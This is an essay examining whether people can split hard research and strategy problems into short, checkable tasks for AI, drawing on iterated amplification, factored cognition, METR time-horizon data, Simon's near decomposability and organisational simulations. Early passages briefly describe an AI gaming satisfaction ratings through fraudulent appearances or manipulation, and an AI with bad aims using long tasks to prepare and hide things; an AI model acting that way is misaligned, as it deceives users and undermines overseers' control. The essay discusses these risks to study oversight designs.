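# Dividing hard problems into short, checkable AI tasks: whether people can do it

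## The proposal: people plan, AI does short tasks

Task decomposition means splitting a large problem into smaller ones that separate workers can solve, and combining their answers. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm their makers never intended, it is the basis of a proposal for getting work out of very capable AI without giving up control. A person keeps the goal and the plan, writes short tasks, gives each one to an AI, checks the results and combines them. Each AI works for an hour or a day and then stops, rather than pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

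Suppose a city needs to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, broke this question into each design's usefulness, total cost and risks, and then broke those up again. Usefulness became questions about which riders gain or lose, how many people will travel and how long they will wait. Cost became construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. A person still has to decide at the end how much money a shorter wait is worth, because answering the smaller questions doesn't settle that.

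A split like this, together with the rule for joining the results, is a *division* (or decomposition) of the problem. Whoever writes it is the *decomposer*, and whoever does one subtask, human or AI, is a *worker*. An *interface* is what the worker on one part must know or assume about another part. The transit division has an interface that is easy to miss. Maintenance costs depend on how many trains run, which depends on the forecast of use, and that forecast is part of the other branch, under usefulness. If the two workers don't communicate, each can work carefully but use different passenger numbers, and the comparison will be wrong.

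A *short checkable task* is a subtask with a stated end point whose result a person can check in much less time, and with less skill, than the task itself would take. "Find the final construction cost of these five tram lines, and give the page of the published accounts where each figure appears" qualifies. The search might take a day, but checking the result takes minutes and no knowledge of trams. "Say which design will serve the city better in 2040" doesn't qualify, even though an AI could write an answer in a minute, because telling a good answer from a merely plausible one would take most of the expertise the person hoped to do without.

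The safety argument starts with training, where developers need a signal that separates good output from bad. The result of a game of Go provides one, but with economic policy or the defence of a large computer network, no single person can judge the work directly, and the real outcome may take years to show. Developers then tend to use a short-term proxy, something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues worried about what happens when a strong system optimises the proxy hard. For example, an AI that maximises users' satisfaction ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into rating it highly. Developers don't need the proxy if a person can judge the result itself.

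Short tasks also limit what an AI system with bad aims can do. Given a month of freedom, it can prepare, hide things and wait. It has much less opportunity to do so if each task lasts an hour and a person reads the output before the next task begins. How much less depends on whether that person understands what the outputs do when combined.

### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, then at the AI company OpenAI, developed a version that he and his co-authors called iterated amplification. It begins with a human expert, H, and an AI assistant, X, that at first answers at random. H receives a question, asks X a fixed number of subquestions one at a time, and then writes a final answer. The researchers train X to reproduce the answers that H and the copies of X give as a group. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate H's choice of subquestions and stands in for H.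 X's help is worthless at first, so X learns only the easy answers that H could give unaided. H can then use those to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these too, and the process repeats, so X is always trained to match a group slightly better than itself. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an "exponentially large team of copies of H". The 2018 experiments used five toy puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and X learned them almost as quickly as when it was trained on the true answers. But H in those tests was a hard-coded algorithm, and the researchers acknowledged that the results did not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's account of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary.

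The research organisation Ought studied *factored cognition*, which means solving a problem through subtasks done by workers who do not see the whole. Ought's 2018 definition, quoted in *Task Decomposition*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, adds that the subtasks are small and "mostly independent". Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. The person asks experts, human or machine, who care only about the score the person gives their answers. One expert answers that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, another that the surgery pays for itself over ten years, and the person can't tell which answer is better. Waiting for the outcome takes too long, and the person lacks the knowledge to follow the experts' reasoning. But the person can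 judge answers to "Which factors are mentioned in the most recent clinical trial?" by looking at the trial. Stuhlmüller planned to build up from questions like that, step by step, to the one about surgery. Ought first tested the approach with people in place of AI, to learn how far they could solve hard problems piecemeal.

If people plan and AI does short tasks, the division of a problem into tasks has to work better than it does in iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues use the division only to train an AI, X. Once X has learned, they discard the division, and X may then handle problems holistically, in ways no person laid out. For training, any improvement is enough: if ten copies of X together do 10% better than one, X can learn from them. Under the proposal, people keep working within the division, so it has to be good enough to get the problem solved. Christiano and colleagues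 also pointed out that copies of an AI can work one after another and don't have office politics, and those advantages apply here too.

### Six claims

The proposal works only if six things are true.

1. Hard research, engineering and strategic problems divide into short tasks. Some jobs plainly do. CeSIA uses the summary of a book, which splits into chapters, then pages, then paragraphs.
2. A person can find the division without first solving the problem. Christiano and colleagues thought decomposing was "strictly easier than solving the task" without the AI's help. The standard objection is that a good division already takes the understanding people wanted from the AI.
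3. A task can carry what its worker needs to know. Whoever summarises page 12 of a novel has no idea that the umbrella on it matters on page 300.
4. The decomposer can specify a task so that passing its check is enough, and a result can't satisfy the wording while missing the purpose.
5. Someone can join the results into a coherent whole.
6. People keep the ability to do all this, including after years in which AI has done the subtasks that used to teach them the trade.

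Any one of these can fail while the other five hold, so each gets its own test in what follows.

### How short is "short"?

The length of task that AI can do has changed a great deal in three years. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this length as a *time horizon* and keeps a running record in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR collects software tasks, measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, and has AI models attempt them. A model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as the human time grows (on a logarithmic scale). The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the AI may take far less.

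In the table METR (2026) released in January, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, has a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested this spring, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of just over three hours.

A project of 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, can be cut into pieces as long as the model's horizon. That makes about 2,700 pieces for GPT-4. For Mythos Preview, it makes 10 at 50% success, or about 52 at 80%. (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours, which would make it 40.) As the horizon grows, the number of pairs of pieces that might need an interface falls faster than the number of pieces. There are more than three and a half million pairs among 2,700 pieces, 1,326 among 52, and 45 among 10. Most pairs in a sensible division don't need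 an interface, but whoever divides the project has to know which ones do.

These figures are uncertain. METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in January, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. In March METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Over that range, the 160-hour project would divide into anywhere from 3 to 30 pieces.

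Some tenfold gains in task length are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30, which cuts the number of pieces from 3,200 to 320, is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

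Some newer estimates are longer and others shorter. By Naam's account, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which would divide the month of work into four or five pieces. He extrapolated this from the index, not from tests on tasks that long. Data from inside the AI companies give much shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, who thinks the popular forecasts are far too fast, used such data to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. The same month of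 work would then need 600 pieces at OpenAI's horizon and more than 1,000 at Google's.

Naam takes the gap as proof that the charts mislead. The gap also reflects who divides the work. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, so somebody has done much of the decomposer's job before the model starts. A researcher's half-formed request at OpenAI has had no such preparation. The 16-hour figure is therefore better read as the length of piece an AI can handle when claims 3 and 4 already hold. METR's human times are also for a general programmer with little prior context, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may finish a task up to ten times faster. If the 160 hours are an expert's hours, the work could need a hundred pieces instead of ten.

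Longer pieces require fewer cuts, fewer interfaces and less writing down, but their results are bigger to check, and at 50% success half of them are wrong. Suppose each failed piece is retried until it succeeds, and that tries are independent (a generous assumption, since a model that fails a task once will often fail it again). The ten 16-hour pieces then take about 20 attempts, and the 52 three-hour pieces about 65. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the person spends 32 hours checking the long pieces and 20 checking the short ones. The short pieces lose that advantage if writing each of the 42 extra tasks takes more than about 17 minutes, which it easily could.

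The one-tenth figure for checking time is also doubtful, because errors are harder to find in a longer result. If a 16-hour piece takes four hours to check, checking the 20 attempts would take the person 80 hours, half the time the whole project would have taken by hand.

Length is also only part of what makes a result hard to check. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, models keep improving where a computer can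 check the answer and lag where the work calls for judgment. In one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's own researchers found none of the designs useful. Because judging the designs took specialists, the task doesn't meet the definition of a short, checkable task, however quickly an AI can finish it.

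## Which problems can be divided

Some problems are easier to divide than others, whoever divides them. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known explanation. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that most complex things people meet, from cells to companies, consist of parts that interact strongly within themselves but only weakly with each other. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*.

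His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough.

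That second property keeps interfaces short. For example, the worker on the transit system's maintenance costs needs only the number of trains, not the passenger surveys it is based on.

Simon conceded that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought nature was full of them anyway, because things built from stable parts have time to form. But he allowed for another explanation, that people fail to notice or understand systems without this structure. If that is even partly right, the problems still unsolved may be less divisible than those already solved.

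### The two watchmakers

Simon makes his argument about stable parts through a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls keep interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora puts ten parts into a subassembly that holds together, ten of those into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 small assemblies. Simon estimated that if the chance of an interruption is 1% at each step, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) repeats the figure.

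Simon's estimate that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch is about twice too high. To join n parts without a break, a watchmaker has to join n − 1 and then take one more step, which sends him back to the start with probability p. The expected number of steps is therefore E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n), so E(n) = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to join 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly of ten, or about 1,174 for the 111 assemblies in a watch, which makes the ratio just under 2,000. Simon counted five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly what Hora loses in an interruption, but nine out of ten attempts succeed, and those take all ten parts.

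The factor of two doesn't undermine Simon's point, and he warned readers not to take the number seriously when he applied it to evolution. The interruption rate matters much more. If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, he is faster, at 1,000 steps against her 1,110. For an AI worker, the equivalent of an interruption is a mistake that spoils the piece it is working on. As AI models manage longer tasks without such mistakes, small pieces save less labour, and the case for them has to rest on letting a person check the work.

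The parable also begins after the difficult part, when Hora has already designed a watch that can be built from subassemblies of ten pieces each. The arithmetic leaves out the time he spent finding that design, and it can't show that every watch can be divided this way.

### Why division pays

A problem with 12 yes-or-no choices has 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. If the choices fall into three independent groups of four, each group has only 16 combinations, so three workers, one per group, can find the best overall combination by checking 48 in total. The essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* describes this as degrees of freedom adding up instead of multiplying, and notes that which choices are independent depends on the problem, not on the solver.

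The saving depends on whether someone can tell that one group is right without looking at the other two. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he will need about 500. In the proposal, the person's check on each short task has to serve as the click, so dividing a problem doesn't produce this saving if its parts can only be judged together.

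Groups in real problems usually share something. Suppose s of the 12 choices affect more than one group. A person can fix those first, let the workers go through their groups, and repeat this for every setting of the shared choices. This raises the number of combinations to check from 48 to at most 48 × 2ˢ. With three shared choices, the maximum is 384, though the actual number is 192 if one comes from each group, because each group then has only three choices left. With seven, the maximum is 6,144, more than the 4,096 combinations of the undivided problem, so dividing it may no longer save any work. Simon found a shared part like this in economics, where most industries trade mainly with a few others but consumer spending has strong links to nearly all of them.

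The number of links a division cuts depends on where the decomposer divides the problem. Suppose the city has picked trams and still has six choices to make. An x marks each pair where one choice affects the other.

| | Route | Stops | Depot | Vehicle | Power supply | Platform height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | | x | x | | x | |
| Stops | x | | x | | | |
| Depot | x | x | | | | |
| Vehicle | | | | | x | x |
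| Power supply | x | | | x | | x |
| Platform height | | | | x | x | |

The route limits where the stops and the depot can go, and crews need a stop near the depot to change shifts. Batteries under the floor raise the vehicle, and with it the platforms. The one link between the two blocks is that the old town doesn't allow overhead wires. If one worker takes route, stops and depot and another takes the rest, the division cuts one of the seven links, and a single sentence about the old town covers it. Now suppose the city gives route, stops and vehicle to the office that consults the public, and depot, power supply and platform height to the engineers. That looks just as sensible on an organisation chart, but it cuts five of the seven. (Software designers choose their modules with this in mind.)

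### Treewidth

*Treewidth* measures how far a problem of this kind can be divided. Each choice is a point, and a line joins two points if some constraint involves both. Overlapping groups of points cover this drawing, and the groups are connected to each other in a tree. Every constraint must fit inside some group, and the groups that contain any one choice must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. If workers solve each group separately and agree on the choices that neighbouring groups share, their answers combine into an answer to the whole problem.

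The tram choices have treewidth 2 and form three groups: route, stops and depot; route and power supply; and vehicle, power supply and platform height. With two options per choice, the workers look at 8 + 4 + 8 = 20 combinations instead of 64. For 12 choices in a chain, where each affects only the next, the treewidth is 1, and the 11 groups of two have 44 combinations in total. If all 12 affect each other, the treewidth is 11, and the only group contains all 12 choices and has 4,096 combinations.

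Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this measure to divide work for language models in *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks*. In one of their examples, Alice has to meet Bob and Charlie separately. She and Charlie are free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon, so booking Charlie for the afternoon makes it impossible to meet Bob. In the main test, models filled in the answers to logic puzzles retold as stories, step by step, seeing either every constraint or only those in the group they were working on. Seeing only the group's constraints raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% for Llama-3-70B, both models from 2024.

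These gains are modest, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary constraint-solving software can solve the puzzles outright. Each puzzle also came with its constraints already written in logical form. The researchers noted that many practical problems can't be written out completely, because the question is ambiguous or the context is vague. Treewidth therefore measures exactly how far a problem can be divided only once somebody has listed what depends on what, and nobody has such a list for most research and strategy questions.

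### Densely linked problems

Tests with teams of AI agents show the harm of dividing a problem in a way that doesn't suit it. But some research tasks divide nearly as cleanly as the three independent groups. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) covers searches in which agents fill in a large table, with the work split into three by company, category or period. Each row depends on little outside its own subtask, so the agents never exchange messages and a program joins the pieces of the table.

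*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget equal. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in a game, where each step constrains the later ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

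Dividing coding tasks also lowers performance, though by less. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three general methods for splitting work among up to four agents. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent completed 76.7% of a set of hard command-line tasks, while the three methods completed between 67.5% and 71.5%. The single agent also did better at writing a whole software project from a requirements document, but two of the three methods beat it on research reports and everyday office tasks.

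A lone agent that scores higher doesn't refute the proposal, because the teams in these tests are meant to improve scores, while the proposal is meant to give humans control. The differences are better read as the performance given up for that control. On the command-line tasks the loss is five to nine percentage points, which a cautious user might accept. A 70% loss on planning is much harder to accept.

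Unlike the work of a parallel team, the proposal's tasks can run one after another, so the steps of a problem can depend on each other. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) tested a planner that assigns computer tasks to several agents at once. The average degree of parallelism was about 2.2 on tasks with separable parts and 1.1 on tasks with dependent steps, and these dependencies affected parallelism more than the subject of the task did. The success rate was nearly the same for both kinds of task, between 45.7% and 48%. A series of short-lived workers can carry out a chain of dependent steps, provided that each needs only a brief account of what the last one did. If step 40 depends on details from steps 3, 11 and 26, that account grows until it contains the whole project.

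### Wicked problems

Dividing a problem into tasks assumes that the problem stays the same while people work on it. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that public policy problems don't. They called such problems *wicked*, as opposed to "tame" problems like a chess puzzle or an equation. Street crime, one of their examples, can be explained by too few police, too many guns or a lack of opportunity, and each explanation points to a remedy. Planners can't state the problem first and solve it afterwards, because what they need to know about it depends on the solutions they have in mind. The work also has no definite end, and no test settles whether a solution was correct.

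For Simon, posing a problem means describing the solution, and solving it means finding the steps that lead there. A wicked problem has no such description at the start, so the rows and columns of the tram table change during the work. If a worker counts journeys and reports that most people in the city never travel through the centre, the question may change from which tram line to build to whether to build trams at all, and the half-finished study of platform heights becomes useless.

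A wicked problem still contains many checkable subtasks, such as counting journeys, looking up what five other cities paid, or collecting the objections from a public meeting. Whoever divides the problem can't write the complete list of subtasks at the outset, along with a rule that turns the results into an answer. Short tasks help here, because a change of question then wastes a few days of work instead of a year's. But someone has to notice that the journey counts have changed the question, and no subtask on the original list covers that.

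### A division can exist without anyone finding it

Sorting the tram table alphabetically, from depot to vehicle, scatters the x's and hides the two blocks. The good division still exists and cuts one link, as before. With six choices there are 15 pairs to check, and a patient person will find the division again. With sixty choices there are 1,770 pairs, and someone has to decide whether each pair is linked before sorting can begin.

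*Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) also objects that the cubicles in Simon's building example are already sorted by room, while tables of real systems usually don't come sorted into groups. Yang's method separates strong links from weak ones and builds groups starting from the strongest, but the cutoff between strong and weak can't be set by mathematics alone and depends on knowledge of the field.

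Even a complete list of links may not be enough to find the best division. Computing treewidth is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Bodlaender, Bonnet and colleagues (2023) proved in *Treewidth is NP-Complete on Cubic Graphs (and related results)* that the problem remains NP-complete even when every point has just three links. According to *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2024), getting arbitrarily close to the best answer is also hard, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP.

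These are worst cases, though, and they matter less than they seem to. *Inapproximability of Treewidth, One-Shot Pebbling, and Related Layout Problems* (2011) explains that when a problem's treewidth stays below a fixed bound, a known method can find the best division in time proportional to the problem's size. A computer can therefore quickly divide just those problems that divide well, if someone gives it the links, but people usually lack them.

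Yuan and colleagues ran into this problem with their AI agents. They say a step depends on an earlier one if the agent would do clearly worse without remembering the earlier step. They look for links whose removal splits the job in two, and hand over to another agent there. But the full set of links exists only once the job is over. With their method, the agent guesses where to hand over as it works. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this roughly matched a single agent on both coding tests and beat it on the other two (55.2% to 51.5% on research reports, 71.8% to 53.6% on everyday tasks). So some of the structure can evidently be seen early enough to use. But the agent making those guesses is doing the job and can see everything that has happened so far, while a person who hands out short tasks sees only what comes back.

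## Whether finding a good division already requires solving the problem

Yuan and colleagues' agent could guess where to split its job because it was in the middle of doing it. The proposal asks a person to make the same guess from outside. Claim 2 holds that a person can, and the standard objection to it rests on three premises:

1. To divide a problem well, the decomposer has to know which of its parts interact.
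2. Learning that is most of the work of solving the problem.
3. The decomposer has to learn it alone, before anyone starts on the subtasks.

If all three are true, a person who can write a good division has already done most of the work, leaving only the easy part for the AI. Christiano and colleagues believe that dividing a task is easier than solving it, but this doesn't contradict the objection, since one job can be easier than another and still take 95% as long. People who make the objection usually leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an AI could help with the learning too.

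### Ways to write 100 as a sum

There are 190,569,291 ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers, ignoring order. A person who listed one per second would need about six years.

An obvious way to divide the problem is by how many numbers the sum contains, which gives 99 pieces, from two numbers to a hundred. The two-number sums are quick to count (there are 50). But there are 190 million sums in all, so at least one piece contains more than 1.9 million, and counting those is much the same problem as the original.

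A better division starts from a more general question. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive integers no larger than k. Some of these sums don't contain k, so their numbers are all k − 1 or smaller, and there are p(n, k − 1) of them. The others contain k at least once. Taking away one k leaves a sum of n − k whose numbers are still no larger than k, and there are p(n − k, k) of those. Therefore

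p(n, k) = p(n, k − 1) + p(n − k, k).

The starting values are p(n, 1) = 1, because the only sum is 1 + 1 + … + 1, and p(0, k) = 1, for the empty sum. If k is larger than n, the entry is the same as the one above it. For n = 5 this gives a small table:

| Largest number allowed | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
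| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A sum of at least two numbers can't contain 5, so the answer is the bottom right entry, p(5, 4) = p(5, 3) + p(1, 4) = 5 + 1 = 6. The six ways are 4 + 1, 3 + 2, 3 + 1 + 1, 2 + 2 + 1, 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Filling in the table takes nine additions, and the other entries are copied.

The same table for 100 takes 4,949 additions of numbers with at most nine digits, or about 27 hours of work at 20 seconds each. Anyone can do or check any of the additions without knowing what they are for, and the last one gives the answer, so this division is nearly perfect by the standards of the proposal. But once somebody has the recurrence, a pocket calculator is enough and no powerful AI is needed. Finding the recurrence was the whole difficulty, so the second premise is plainly true in this case.

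Problems differ in how much of their difficulty lies in finding a good division and how much in the labour that follows. In the transit comparison, a person needs a few minutes to see that usefulness, cost and risk all matter, but months to find the figures. The sums puzzle is an extreme case because almost none of its difficulty is labour.

Finding the recurrence is also much harder than checking it. A patient reader who could never have found the recurrence can confirm it from the four-sentence argument above. This difference matters if an AI proposes the division and a person only has to approve it.

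### A formal version of the objection

The economists Luigi Marengo and Giovanni Dosi modelled the same difficulty for firms in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (2005). They describe a problem as N components with two possible states each, which gives 2ᴺ possible solutions. A ranking orders these from best to worst, with a single best solution. A division sorts the components into blocks, which may overlap.

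The search can start from any solution. Each step changes some or all of the components in one block, and the change is kept if the whole solution ranks higher than before. A division works if this process can reach the best solution from every starting point. The ideal division is the working division whose largest block is as small as possible, because adding one component to that block doubles the expected search time.

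Marengo and Dosi's example has three yes-or-no choices. The best solution is yes to the first choice only, and the second-best is yes to the second only. The first choice could be whether to build a tunnel under the old town, and the second whether to build a track through it, where the city needs one of them and building both or neither is worse. Suppose the city starts with the track and a separate worker handles each choice. The first worker can only add the tunnel and the second can only remove the track. Either change makes things worse, so they keep the track. A single worker handling both choices could swap the track for the tunnel. In Marengo and Dosi's ranking, three of the eight starting points always lead to the second-best solution when each choice has its own worker.

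Some problems have no useful division in this sense. If the second-best solution differs from the best in every component, the only sure way to improve on it is to change every component at once.

Marengo and Dosi state that computing the ideal division is "more difficult than solving the problem itself". Their procedure begins with every component in its own block, checks whether every solution leads to the best one, merges the smallest blocks that fail, and repeats. But the procedure needs a ranking of all 2ᴺ solutions as input, so anyone who can start it already knows the best solution.

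That alone doesn't rule out a quicker procedure, but making certain that a division works can require nearly solving the problem first. Take again the 12 yes-or-no choices in three independent groups of four, with one worker per group. Suppose a sceptic who doubts that the groups are independent has ranked every combination except one, and the best so far is B. If the remaining combination is better than B but differs from it in more than one group, the workers would have stopped at B, because none of them could have reached the better combination alone. The sceptic therefore has to check it. The same is true of every combination that differs from B in more than one group, which is 4,050 of the 4,096.

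This supports the objection under strict assumptions. The sceptic can learn how choices interact only by ranking whole solutions, but people who divide real problems usually know more than that. The city's engineers know that batteries under the floor require higher platforms, and they learned this without comparing 64 complete tram systems.

The sceptic also requires a division certain to lead to the best solution. Marengo and Dosi instead count any of the best few solutions as a success. The more solutions they accept, the smaller the blocks can be. In 100 random problems with no exact division, the blocks shrank once second-best solutions were good enough. Marengo and Dosi also acknowledge that fixing the list of components biases their analysis against dividing, since in practice a worker who receives a task can divide it again. Whoever divides the problem may then need to get only the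 first cut right, which requires knowing much less than the whole list of links.

Relaxing the standard matters because even sparse links between components can prevent an exact division into small blocks. An earlier paper by Marengo, Dosi and colleagues (2000), *The Structure of Problem-Solving Knowledge and the Structure of Organisations*, reports that for a family of random problems that biologists use, the exact division usually puts all or nearly all the components in a single block, even when each component's contribution depends on only one or two others.

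The same paper also shows that any problem can be made completely divisible by describing it differently, which seems to point the other way. If the solutions are numbered from worst to best and each number is written in binary, changing any 0 to a 1 gives a better solution, so each digit can go to a separate worker. This description doesn't help in practice because writing it requires the full ranking. But the recurrence for 100 is also a new description of its problem, and its inventor found it without listing 190 million sums. The formal result is about methods that work on every problem. A particular problem may have a shortcut, and the objection then depends on who can find it.

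### Simulated organisations that search for a division

Organisations rarely wait until they know the right division. They try one and see how well it works, and economists have simulated this too. Marengo and colleagues gave a problem with 12 components to 180 simulated agents. They assigned 30 agents to each of six fixed divisions, which split the problem into equal blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 components. When the true blocks had four components, every agent with blocks of four found the best solution. Most agents with smaller blocks got stuck, and those that left the problem whole improved slowly but steadily.

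The researchers then added competition by replacing the 30 worst agents with copies of better ones after every ten changes. The right division came to dominate on problems with true blocks of two, three, four or six. Nobody had told the agents which division was right, so trial and selection can find a right division. But Marengo and colleagues had included it among the six candidates, out of more than four million ways to sort 12 components into separate blocks.

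On the problem that didn't divide, only agents that left it whole were sure of finding the best solution, but faster agents with wrong divisions outcompeted them. In a run by Marengo and Dosi, search with every component in its own block improved quickly and was ahead for the first 180 steps, then stopped improving. The undivided search was still improving after 3,000 steps and eventually reached the best solution. A person who judges a division by its early progress will therefore tend to choose one with too many cuts. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2007) found the same advantage for over-division on problems that are complex but stable. On problems that keep changing, they found that search in separate modules is inefficient in the long run, which counts against dividing wicked problems.

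Stephan Leitner, who studies organisations at the University of Klagenfurt, simulated departments that had to learn the division themselves. In his *On the Role of Incentives in Evolutionary Approaches to Organizational Design* (2021), five departments share 15 yes-or-no decisions. In the divisible version, the decisions form five independent groups of three, but each department starts with three picked at random. A department changes one of its decisions, watches whether the results of its other decisions change, and updates its belief about which decisions interact. Every 25 rounds, the departments can trade decisions.

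The outcome depended on how much the departments cared about each other's results. When each cared only about its own, a firm that started with the right division reached its limit almost at once, and the firms that had to learn were slower and never caught up. When departments gave equal weight to their own results and everyone else's, the learners caught up. When they gave three quarters of the weight to everyone else's, departments that ignored interactions and traded decisions for immediate gain ended up ahead of the firm with the right division.

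Leitner (2022), in *Collaborative search and autonomous task allocation in organizations of learning agents*, also measured how close the learned divisions came to the true one. A perfect division of a divisible problem scores 1, and only about 10% of cases reached 0.5. Firms with mostly unselfish departments still did at least as well as firms with the correct division. This counts against the first premise, since these departments performed well without knowing which parts interacted.

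The departments had advantages that the proposal doesn't offer, though. Each one saw an exact score for each of its own decisions after every round, and had at least 150 rounds. Research and strategy seldom provide such exact and frequent feedback. The departments that did well also cared about the whole firm. An AI worker that only has to pass the check on its own task is like a selfish department, and a poor division did the most harm when departments were selfish. A decomposer could ask workers to judge their results by the whole project, but they would then have to see the whole project, and the tasks would no longer be small and separate.

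### Firms, lawyers and conflicting interests

In 2022, critics of factored cognition drew on experience from real organisations. They pointed out that most people who have worked in an office of more than a dozen have seen thinking work divided badly, and that people who can coordinate it well are scarce and expensive. Assembly lines and markets for interchangeable parts show that some work can be divided very well. But a large research problem has many subproblems, and the proposal works only if nearly all of them can be divided. If there are 50 and each has a 98% chance of being divisible, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is 36%. A single failure matters less if the piece that can't be divided is small enough for one person or one AI to do whole.

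Companies with a thousand employees achieve things no individual can, but that doesn't settle whether Claim 2 is true, because a large group can let its best engineer do the hard part alone. Claim 2 requires a group to do as well when no member does a large piece of the work. Ought set out to measure this with its relays of people.

Dividing the work on a contract between just two people raises the same difficulty. A client wants an agreement with a supplier and hires a lawyer to write it. The client knows the business and the lawyer knows the law, but some decisions need both, such as what happens if the supplier goes bankrupt halfway through or a competitor of the client buys the supplier. The answer depends on the law and on what the client wants, which the client has never thought about. A good lawyer therefore spends much of the time asking questions. The client couldn't have written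 those questions into the task in advance, because it takes a lawyer to know that they arise.

This example supports the first premise and weakens the third. The client can't find the interface alone, but the expert can find it and present it as a series of questions the client can answer. An AI worker could do the same if the task lets it ask questions.

The failures of human institutions may be a poor guide to what copies of one AI could do. Economists attribute much of the waste in firms to conflicting interests, which lead people to hide information, claim credit for other people's work, and defend their budgets. Copies that share a goal would have no reason to do this. Critics answer that even startups of about 20 people who want the same thing have trouble coordinating, because none of them knows how a delay or a change affects the others until someone asks.

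The simulations partly support each side. Marengo and colleagues deliberately left conflicts of interest out of their model, and their agents still got stuck when the division was wrong, so conflict can't be the whole explanation. But Leitner changed only what the departments cared about, and that decided whether they could make up for a bad start. The proposal uses short tasks because people may not be able to trust the AI's aims, so its supporters can't also assume that the workers share the person's goals.

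### Borrowing a division

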